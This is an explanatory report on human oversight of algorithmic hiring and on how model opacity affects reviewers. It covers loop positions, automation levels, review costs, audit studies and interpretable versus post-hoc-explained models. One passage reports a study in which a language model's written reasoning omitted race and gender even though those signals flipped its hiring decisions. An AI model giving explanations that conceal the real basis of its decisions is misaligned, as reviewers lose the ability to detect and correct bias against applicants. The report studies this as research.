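# How much human involvement algorithmic decisions need, and what opaque models do to human oversight

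## Where a human can take part in an automated personnel decision

Algorithmic decision-making means using a computed output, such as a score, rank or recommendation, to make or guide a decision about a person. Banks use it to decide on loans, and courts use it to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Employers use it to screen job applicants, and some use it to decide pay, promotions and terminations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

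Automated personnel systems usually leave people something to do. A recruiter may read every file before looking at the score, approve a list of names without opening any of the files, or check once a month whether the totals look odd. Human involvement varies in how many cases people see, when they see them, how much information and time they have, and how much power they have to change the result. More involvement costs money and causes delay, and it can make decisions worse as well as better, so an organisation has to decide how much it wants and where. That decision is harder when the people concerned cannot tell how or why a model produced its output, which researchers call opacity.

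### From personnel records to a decision

Most of the systems at issue use a learned model, a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data rather than from a programmer. To build one for hiring, a developer collects records of people and labels each as a positive or negative example. A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer can then run the model on someone new.

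Bommasani and colleagues had access to data from one vendor, pymetrics, on about 4 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each role, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The resulting model estimates how closely an applicant's game results resemble those of the current employees. Whether this predicts job performance depends on which employees the employer picked.

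Other developers use different labels. According to *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), LinkedIn Recruiter's algorithm learns from recruiters' choices because LinkedIn cannot see how candidates later perform. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that the developers at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, used candidates' positive or negative replies to recruiters. So a high score can mean that a candidate resembles current staff, appeals to recruiters, or is probably interested. A reviewer (the person who examines a model's output on a case) who takes any of these for a forecast of job performance starts the review with a mistaken idea of what the score means.

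A score becomes a decision through a threshold or a ranking. The pymetrics models give each applicant a number between 0 and 1, and a cut at 0.5 divides "recommend" from "do not recommend". Some clients prefer three colours or five bands. On average 41.8% of applications fall below the cut, but the number that pass can vary because the standard is fixed. Jobindex uses a ranking instead. Its model scores how well each CV matches the job advert, and recruiters see the CVs at the top. A ranking fixes how many applicants get through, so the score they need depends on who else applied.

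Suppose a firm has 10,000 applicants for 200 posts. A threshold with pymetrics' average pass rate would leave 5,820 people, and somebody would still have to choose 200 of them. Keeping the top 600 of a ranking would eliminate 9,400 people, and the 600th and 601st scores might differ only in the third decimal place. Without a model, reading each file for six minutes would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. Glancing at each for thirty seconds would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks.

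### From screening to dismissal

In the data behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, an average posting draws 233 applicants, of whom about 36 pass screening, 7 pass the first interview and 2 receive offers. About 85% of applicants get no further than screening, when the employer knows least about them. Software can also act before screening. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists commercial tools that write job descriptions and search for candidates, then tools that parse CVs, score games, predict personality and analyse video interviews. Someone the search tool leaves out never becomes an applicant, so there is no rejection for anyone to review.

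At the interview stage, software may transcribe and rate recorded answers. At the offer stage, it may propose a salary. After hiring, the same list includes tools that predict who will leave, which an employer could use to decide whom to promote or retain. Promotion usually involves fewer people than screening, and their managers know them. The number of pay decisions varies more. An annual rise is one decision per worker, but a delivery platform that prices each job by algorithm makes thousands of small decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. Dismissal typically concerns one person, who has months or years of records and whom the employer can ask for an explanation. Six minutes may be more than enough for a first look at a CV, but it would be far too short for reviewing a dismissal.

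### In, on and out of the loop

Kaya and Bogers take the three usual terms for a human's position from earlier work by Methnani and colleagues. With a human in the loop, a person decides or approves each case. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. With the human out of the loop, no person acts on individual cases. At the firm with 10,000 applicants, a recruiter in the loop might have to confirm every rejection before it goes out. A recruiter on the loop might have the chance to stop rejections that otherwise go out at midnight, and a recruiter out of the loop would have no part in them.

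Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop by asking what the process would do without that person. With a human in the loop, no decision comes out until that person contributes. A human on the loop can redirect the process, but it runs anyway. If every recruiter at the firm stayed home for a week, no rejections would go out under the first arrangement, and all of them would go out under the second. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. Someone who must click "approve" on each case is still in the loop even if they click without looking.

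The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors feed a controller that drives machinery, and a human can be part of the circuit. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that decision systems contain no such circuit, and that describing a human as in, on or beside the loop does little to explain who controls what. Hiring supports this in at least one respect, since the same system can involve a person in decisions about some applicants but not others. Employers that use pymetrics choose whom to interview or hire, but applicants below the cutoff are likely to be rejected without any human consideration. An employer could truthfully say that a human makes every hiring decision even if no human considered most of the applicants it rejected.

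### A graded scale, and what it leaves out

Engineers have long distinguished more than three positions. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels, listed here with a hiring equivalent for each.

| Level | What the computer does | At the firm with 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Recruiters read and decide everything |
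| 2 | Sets out all the options | Software puts all 10,000 applicants in one table |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Recruiters see 600 names |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Each file carries "interview" or "reject" |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if a person approves | The letter goes out when a recruiter clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The letter goes out after 48 hours unless a recruiter stops it |
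| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | Recruiters receive a list of letters sent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person on request | Recruiters can look up what went out |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform a person | Recruiters hear only of cases that the software flags |
| 10 | Acts without any human part | Recruiters hear nothing |

The scale includes several steps between full manual work and full automation, but treats them all alike. Baum and Laux observe that the person's role changes in kind between level 5, where the system acts only with the person's approval, and level 6, where it acts unless the person vetoes the decision. The numbering records this as one more increment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens knew that one number could not describe a whole system, so they proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and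 carrying it out. Even so, a firm whose recruiters spend six minutes on each file before clicking is at level 5, as is a firm whose recruiters spend two seconds.

Five dimensions describe more of the differences between firms that automate personnel decisions: what share of cases people see, when they take part, what information and time they have, how much authority they have to change the result, and how much they influence the model's design.

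When hours are fixed, reviewing more files leaves less time for each. In the 83 hours it takes to glance at every file, reviewers could instead read about 830 files, or one in twelve, for six minutes each. Someone then has to choose which 830, and if the model chooses them, its worst mistakes may be among the files nobody reads. In practice, recruiters at Jobindex can search more than 180,000 CVs, and for an average job they view about 106 and contact about 23.

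Baum and Laux distinguish monitoring as decisions happen, periodic review afterwards, and limits that people set in advance. It matters to the individual whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If a firm holds its rejections until a Friday review, the reviewer can still overturn them. An audit in March of rejections sent in February can only improve the next round, unless the firm reopens old cases. For this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Later review can still find shifts in ratings between groups of applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns this task to a separate layer of oversight, because a reviewer working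 through single files would have trouble seeing such shifts.

The same paper uses a hiring case to show why a reviewer needs more than the final score. Software transcribes an applicant's video interview, and a second module rates the applicant's suitability from the transcript. The transcription may contain more errors for some applicants, for example because of an accent or a poor microphone, and the rating then rests on words the applicant never said. A reviewer who sees only a final score, such as 0.41, has no reason to suspect these errors. In the design that Gaube and colleagues describe, the reviewer checks the transcription error rate and the audio, and can set the rating aside and assess the applicant independently.

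A heavy workload may keep people from using their authority to override an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers were allowed to override the algorithm, but the EDPS recounts that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. This is nominal involvement, in which people formally approve decisions but do not examine or change them in practice.

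Influence over design can outweigh everything a reviewer does later, but it is easy to overlook because it comes before anyone applies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a pymetrics client shapes its model mainly by choosing the example employees. At the firm, whoever chose those 50 people would affect all 10,000 scores without opening an application. The EDPS wants workers' representatives to take part at this stage. A manager who chooses the examples carefully and then lets the model run has been heavily involved on this dimension and hardly at all on the other four, so no single scale can describe that manager's involvement.

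### What the firm saves and what it risks

If the firm lets the model make every decision, it saves nearly all of the 1,000 hours and can answer applicants within days. Its decisions are also more consistent, because models like those of pymetrics always give the same inputs the same score. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) that automation can handle many applications consistently and quickly, but warns of risks to candidates.

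The software is also consistent in its mistakes. Suppose it misreads a foreign qualification held by 400 of the 10,000 applicants. It may reject all 400, whereas a tired recruiter would probably judge only some of them wrongly. The firm may never discover the error, because it can observe the performance only of people it hires.

Full human involvement takes the 1,000 hours, and if ten recruiters share the work to finish sooner, they may apply ten slightly different standards. But they might also recognise the foreign qualification, notice a garbled file, or take account of something that the model never received as input. Even so, Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the research laboratory of the French data protection authority, concludes that human intervention does not always improve an automated system's results and can worsen them.

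Much of the trouble comes from two opposite habits. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Barot reports that very short deliberation leads people to follow the algorithm closely, which is a reason not to rely on a thirty-second review. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even where it outperforms people. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even though those forecasts had up to about twice the error.

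If the firm's recruiters showed automation bias, it would pay for 83 hours of review and get the model's list back almost unchanged, including its treatment of foreign qualifications. With algorithm aversion, recruiters would replace some good rankings with worse ones, and the firm would pay for the same hours. Counting how often recruiters overrule the model would not show which of their changes were right, or which of the scores they left alone were wrong.

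## What makes a model opaque, and which checks remain possible

To correct the right scores, a recruiter needs some idea of why the model gave them. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three possible obstacles to this, and Langer and König apply the distinction to personnel decisions in *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity*. The first is secrecy. A vendor may hide its model from competitors, and an employer may hide its criteria so that applicants cannot game them. The second is lack of expertise. Personnel staff usually have no training in programming, and even a linear regression is opaque to someone who has never studied statistics. The third is the complexity of the function the model has learned.

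Langer and König illustrate complexity with software that rates video interviews. Every word, video frame and second of audio can be an input. One module condenses this material into quantities with no everyday meaning. Another, often a neural network (a model that passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights), has learned from past applicants how to turn those quantities into a rating. Knowing how the first module works does not explain how the second one does. The network's internal quantities may not match any concept a person would use, so even its developers may see all the numbers and not know why an applicant got 0.41.

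Removing one kind of opacity may not remove another. If the vendor published every weight in the network, the network would no longer be secret, but the recruiter still would not understand it. A statistics course would help the recruiter understand a regression, but it would hardly help with the network.

### Opaque to whom

The same model can be clear to one person and opaque to another. The developer has the code and the training data, which is enough to understand a simple model. The firm that buys the model may get only a demonstration and a contract, although it has to make sure the system is lawful and suits its purposes. Recruiters see a score, perhaps with a few lines of comment. Yet Langer and König point out that recruiters have to explain results to candidates and managers, and should notice when the system stops working properly. A candidate may see only a rejection letter, and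 even where the law entitles the candidate to an explanation, a recruiter cannot pass on reasons the vendor never supplied.

Candidates have the advantage of knowing whether the facts about them are right. A developer might find that the model had received "no degree" for an applicant and have no reason to doubt it. An applicant who did have a degree would spot the mistake at once if shown the record.

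Not everyone wants less opacity. Langer and König note that a recruiter may work faster with a score alone than with a long explanation, and that platform workers sometimes find and exploit quirks the developers did not know about.

### One application, three models

The firm's software misreads the foreign qualifications of 400 applicants. One of them has a Turkish degree in logistics and is applying for a job as a warehouse supervisor.

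The firm might use a checklist with five weighted items: 3 points for a relevant qualification, 3 for two years' experience, 2 for a forklift licence, 1 for a second language and 1 for being free to work shifts. The pass mark is 8, and the applicant gets 7. A recruiter can see the zero beside "qualification", find the degree on the CV and correct the total to 10. This model is interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The recruiter can also see how much a degree counts and challenge the weight if 3 points seems too much.

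The firm might instead use a tree ensemble. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. With 500 trees and six questions per tree, 3,000 answers go into this applicant's score of 0.46, just below the cutoff of 0.5. The recruiter could check any single answer. But the degree might come up in 200 of the trees, each time in combination with different questions, so no single line of the calculation shows how much the missing degree lowered the score.

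A language model would take the text of the CV and the job advert and produce a score with a paragraph of reasons. Its calculation runs through billions of numbers, none of them labelled "qualification" for the recruiter to look up. If the reasons mention "limited formal training", that is a useful lead, but the score may have had a different cause, because the model generates its reasons as it generates any other text. The language model might also be the only one of the three to recognise the Turkish degree. An opaque model can be right more often than a transparent one, which is why firms are tempted to use it.

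### What a reviewer can still check

A reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a score has at least five checks left.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the inputs | A misread qualification, a garbled transcript, someone else's record | A bad rule applied to correct inputs |
| Judge the case independently | A disagreement between reviewer and model | Which of them is wrong, and any error they share |
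| Test the output for plausibility | Gross faults, such as a high score for a half-empty CV | Errors that look reasonable |
| Vary an input and rerun the model | Whether that input affects this score | Why it does, and the effect of inputs nobody varied |
| Examine results in aggregate | Differences between groups, and changes over time | Which individual decisions were wrong |

Verifying inputs matters more when there are many of them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It needs more than 130 entries per defendant. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 5% for the five-item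 checklist.

A reviewer's independent judgement is most informative when it is reached before seeing the score. Barot describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors' diagnoses got better or worse with the quality of the advice they received, whether it was labelled "AI" or "human", possibly because they had not made up their own minds first. Combining the reviewer's judgement with the score is also difficult when the reviewer does not know what the score already accounts for. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to add themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A recruiter who learns that an applicant spent a two-year gap caring for a parent cannot tell whether the model has already marked the applicant down for the gap, or by how much.

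A reviewer who tests a model by varying its inputs needs permission to rerun it and has to guess which inputs matter. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised CVs written for Singapore and found that the models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from hobbies, and that this measurably affected which candidates did well. A test that changed only the name would have missed this. The instructions given with the CV matter too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models with anti-bias instructions treated Black and white applicants almost alike when the test left out realistic details. When the instructions included details such as the company's name and culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10%, the two groups' interview rates differed by up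 to 12%. So a reviewer should run such tests with the live system's exact instructions.

Some faults show up only across many decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran more than 24,000 paired job postings through each of 14 language models. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. An audit of the 2023 model would have been misleading about the 2024 one. An audit also finds only the differences it looks for. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that across 29 models, female and Black candidates had an advantage while disabled candidates were penalised, which an employer checking only race and gender would have missed.

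### Identical CVs, different scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, shows how much an outsider can find out with these checks. The British privacy charity opened free trial accounts on Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that score applicants by how well they match a job. It posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members then each sent one CV to all ten adverts for one role.

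Talenteria's scores for the legal officer's CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and its scores for the technologist's CV ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving it 28% eight times out of ten, but it gave a version of that CV written by ChatGPT 55% once and 78% another time. The staff also gave the same scripted answers in 16 of Talenteria's automated video interviews, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. These interviews were not quite identical, because the software's follow-up questions varied.

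Privacy International told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, but the platform did not apply the rule consistently. Two of the ten legal officer applications scored below 6, and the platform left both unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. It also rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. A recruiter looking at a single application would have seen no sign of these errors. Each score came with a written summary, but the summaries did not explain how the platform reached the score. One candidate scored 7 out of 10 with a summary that listed under three years of relevant experience, against a seven-year threshold for a higher score, and a lack of depth in human rights.

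A plausibility check would also have caught that the ChatGPT versions of the CVs outscored the versions the staff had written, even though they still had unfilled placeholders where details of the degree should have been. Talenteria (2026) replied that its software does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to the advert contains more matching terms. If so, secrecy gave the employer little protection against gaming, since applicants needed only the advert and ChatGPT.

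Talenteria also said that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 models and that it now lets recruiters override scores, which they could not do during the tests. It added that qualified human reviewers also sometimes weigh the same CV differently. Manatal did not respond. The exact spreads may well differ for today's product or for paying customers, but ten runs were enough to show that the same CV could pass or fail by chance.

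This kind of randomness makes it harder to learn how a model works by changing an input. Privacy International added a language requirement to a job on Manatal, and a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. On a platform where scores can move 23 points when nothing changes, a ten-point rise may be due to chance. A reviewer would have to run both versions many times and compare the averages, whereas one comparison is enough for consistent models like those of pymetrics.

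### Replacing the opaque model

Complexity has two technical remedies. A developer can build a model that people can follow or add explanations to one that they cannot. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for the first whenever a decision deeply affects someone's life.

Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones on well-prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as years of experience. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more from understanding the results, which let them find and correct errors in the data. COMPAS predicts rearrest no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. A vendor would struggle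 to charge for such a simple model, which Rudin sees as a major obstacle to change. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed policy that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

Recent results on tabular data mostly support Rudin, though interpretable models are slightly less accurate in some cases. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, where opaque ensembles did slightly better than decision trees and rule lists. Newer designs narrow the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, but did slightly worse than the best opaque models on some. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via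 In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports 82.88% accuracy over 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the opaque model it modifies. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of past cases, and users can see the weights. In hiring, a recruiter could see which past employees most affected an applicant's score. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so the recruiter might not learn why those employees mattered.

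Interpretable models can also take more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep a model very small took significantly longer to train. The extra time seems a small drawback for a model that will be used to judge thousands of people. Since all these results come from general benchmarks, an employer would still have to build both an interpretable and an opaque model on its own data to find out what it would lose by choosing the interpretable one.

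Rudin's case is weaker for text and video. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that simple models often do poorly on complex tasks, while deep neural networks can pick out useful information from very large inputs. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. The objection applies to much of hiring, because firms assess text in CVs and video in recorded interviews. A firm could instead have applicants fill in a form and score the answers with a checklist, but it would lose any information the form did not cover. It could also use a language model only to extract the five checklist items from each CV. The extraction would be opaque, but a recruiter could check the results against the CV and follow the rest of the scoring.

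### Explaining the opaque model

The other remedy is to explain an opaque model's output afterwards, using a separate method or the model itself. Such a post-hoc explanation may list the inputs that mattered most or identify a change that would have altered the result, such as one more year of experience.

Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would be equivalent to that model, and the firm could use the explanation instead. Some methods fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%. At the firm, that would be 1,000 applicants, and nobody would know which ones.

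A model that perfectly imitates an opaque model's outputs could still rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation of a hiring model could similarly attribute a rejection to an applicant's postcode when the model had used the applicant's school.

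Language models write their own explanations, which are much easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10–11% more often. For 63 CVs, changing only the signs of race or gender flipped the decision, yet the reasoning never mentioned either. A reviewer would have found ordinary remarks about skills and experience. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking models for reasons did not reliably reduce bias either, and may have increased it in some of them.

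An explanation might still help if it made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but early experiments were discouraging. Barot describes a 2021 study in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, some with a model's recommendation and a brief justification. Clinicians given a wrong recommendation did worse than those given none. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people, in which those who could see a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

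Better-written explanations have not solved this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was set to be right 75% of the time. Explanations written by the model raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants rejected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. With explanations, participants made more correct decisions overall, but only because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right.

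Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This made them accept correct advice 4.9 points more often, but reject wrong advice 6.1 points less often. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the net effect is a gain of about two points in participants' accuracy. If the effects stayed the same, showing the separate conclusions would lower accuracy once the model was right less than about 55% of the time. Participants who had both the explanations and the separate conclusions judged 66.9% of cars correctly, still fewer than the model on its own. The participants were ordinary car buyers, and experienced recruiters might be more discerning about CVs.

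Explanations seem to help when people can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations kept people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. For the warehouse job, a recruiter who is told "weak qualifications" has nothing specific to look up. If the explanation were "No logistics qualification under Education", the recruiter could check that line of the CV and find the Turkish degree.

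### When people overrule the algorithm they understand

Understanding an algorithm can also make people too ready to correct it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many products to send to each of a fashion company's stores. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, employees got recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the other half from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

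Employees overruled the simple average more often than the other algorithm. In interviews, they told stories about why it had produced a surprising number, and came to believe through these stories that they knew better. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". When the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and less revenue.

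This does not prove that opacity alone made people more accepting. The employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers attribute its acceptance to that knowledge combined with the difficulty of questioning the model. Sending handbags to shops also differs from hiring, where a recruiter may know something about an applicant that the model does not. In that case, overruling the model could be right.

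Clear information about results may have the opposite effect from clear information about the algorithm. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, the clothing chain Zara gave its managers feedback on the revenue from their pricing decisions and made it easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the pricing software most often then followed it more. Recruiters don't get this kind of feedback on the people they reject.

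## How opacity pushes organisations towards less or more involvement

The tree ensemble gives the Turkish applicant for the warehouse job a score of 0.46, and the recruiter cannot see why. If the recruiter accepts this score and the next few hundred in the same way, the firm is close to letting the model decide. If the recruiter distrusts the score and reads every file in full, the model saves little of the work it was supposed to save. Opacity can lead to either reaction, but so can a backlog, a shortage of applicants or a quarrel between departments. A firm that changes how much its people do is therefore not necessarily reacting to opacity.

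### Nothing specific to disagree with

A recruiter normally has to believe that something specific went wrong before overruling a score. The checklist's zero for "qualification" gives the recruiter something specific to dispute, but a score of 0.46 with no explanation is much harder to challenge. Even if the recruiter likes the applicant, the model may have detected something the recruiter missed.

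Some of the best evidence comes from another field, radiology. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a large US hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without explanation, which made radiologists in all three departments less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the results into account, after working out how each result related to their own reading. The others regularly ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

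The same lack of reasons can push human involvement either way, because a radiologist may ignore the tool and make the whole decision, or accept its output without reflection and make hardly any of it. Opacity seems to be a cause, because the uncertainty came from disagreements that nobody could explain. It cannot be the only cause, since the lung cancer specialists also had an opaque tool but put a lot of extra work into questioning it, even though they were already overstretched.

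Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let clinicians see how a model reached its recommendation, so they can decide whether to change their own judgement. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard says that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol would rather give AI and radiologists clearly separate roles than have them share one.

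Recruiters are probably in a weaker position than radiologists to question a tool's output. The radiologists formed a judgement first and could compare it with the tool's, whereas a recruiter who starts from a ranked list may never form one.

### What it costs to check

Recruiters can accept a score with one click, but they need time to justify disagreeing with it. Suppose the firm's recruiters have 83 hours for 10,000 files, or thirty seconds each, and 500 of the scores look odd. If the scores are opaque, the recruiters have to read those 500 files at six minutes each, which takes 50 hours and leaves about 13 seconds for each of the other files. With the five-item checklist, they might need only a minute per odd score to compare the points with the CV, which would leave 28 seconds for each of the others. Opacity therefore makes a shortage of time worse, and an outsider who sees recruiters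 accepting scores with little scrutiny will have trouble telling whether the cause is opacity or lack of time.

### A manager against a score

A manager who takes the time to disagree with an algorithm may still have to win an argument about it. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) describe such arguments in *Hiring Algorithms*, a study of a European multinational they call MultiCo. Over seven months, they spent 726 hours observing its graduate recruitment, in which more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee places. The findings are preliminary but show in unusual detail what people did with the algorithm's scores.

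In 2018 MultiCo replaced its standard online tests with games from an outside vendor. A model compared each applicant's traits with those of the company's top performers, 40 of whom had played the games in a pilot, and gave a match percentage. The human resources (HR) team wanted a human in the loop at every step, so the software rejected nobody automatically. Recruiters met weekly and rejected applicants whose percentage fell below a fixed threshold.

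One sales manager wanted to hire an intern who had done well in the job but failed the games. The manager was furious and told the HR team, "Our human assessment should be leading." The HR team replied that consistency was important, and the manager could not hire the intern. The manager had months of direct evidence about the intern, far more than most reviewers have about an applicant.

This shows a push towards less involvement, but opacity explains little of it. The intern knew roughly what the problem was, joking that a score of 30% meant "I cannot concentrate", which was "kind of true". The HR team was defending a common standard and would probably have defended a transparent checklist too. Opacity may have had more effect on how the manager could argue. A manager who can see that concentration counts for 3 points out of 10 can say that this is too much for a sales job, while one who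 sees only a match percentage has to challenge the whole test.

The recruiters themselves often departed from the rule. For the management programme in Germany, which attracted plenty of applicants, they kept the threshold at 85% or higher. For the supply programme in the UK, they had to be less selective. They also made exceptions for people just below the line, asking, for example, "Can we give him a chance?" These recruiters were more involved in the decisions, but mainly because they had places to fill. The HR manager worried about consistency and asked the data scientists for separate thresholds, fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. People would then have used their judgement to design the rule rather than to decide individual cases.

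According to Business Report's *How AI hiring systems may be oversimplifying 'fairness'*, a three-year study of a global consumer goods company, apparently the same one, found that consistency tended to take priority. The company's AI assessments made hiring more standardised, but gradually narrowed the pool of candidates and left less room for local context and managers' judgement. Business Report was summarising an article by the same researchers, *New Research on AI and Fairness in Hiring* (2025).

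Professional ambition also played a part. In a 2024 chapter, *Hiring algorithms: redefining professional roles with artificial intelligence*, the three researchers report that HR professionals embraced an AI hiring tool as a chance to raise their own standing, rather than seeing it as a threat to their expertise. People with that motive might defend a score against a manager's objections even if they could not explain it.

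### Letting the machine take the blame

A model can also be convenient for someone who has to make an unpleasant decision. Managers who dismiss an employee on their own judgement have to answer for it, but if they follow a score, they can point to that instead. If the score is opaque, nobody can challenge the specific reasons behind it. If managers think this way, they are likely to hand dismissals to an algorithm more readily than promotions.

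Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this on 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being the chief information officer of a large company and predicted how well ten employees would perform, using eight pieces of information about each. Some learned that the company would promote employees who scored above a certain level, and others that it would dismiss those who scored below one. All participants could leave the predictions to an algorithm about as accurate as they were.

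About 25% delegated the dismissals and 21% delegated the promotions, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjusting for participants' confidence in the algorithm and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that dismissals were less likely to be delegated than promotions, but that difference could also be chance. The abstract mentions a "tendency" to delegate dismissals, which these figures don't support.

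Seeing the algorithm at work did make a difference. Half the groups first watched it make ten predictions and saw the error in each one. Only 15% of these participants then delegated, compared with 30% of those who had not seen the predictions. As in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the algorithm's mistakes were more inclined to keep the decision. Participants with more confidence in the algorithm were also more likely to delegate. However, the researchers asked about confidence only after the predictions, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

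The experiment did not vary opacity, so nobody had to choose between a model they could understand and one they could not. Participants also had little reason to fear blame, because no real employee lost a job. A manager who has to face the person afterwards might behave differently. The idea that opaque models attract people who want to avoid blame is plausible but still unproven, and more than three quarters of the participants chose to make the predictions themselves.

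### Why employers bring people back in

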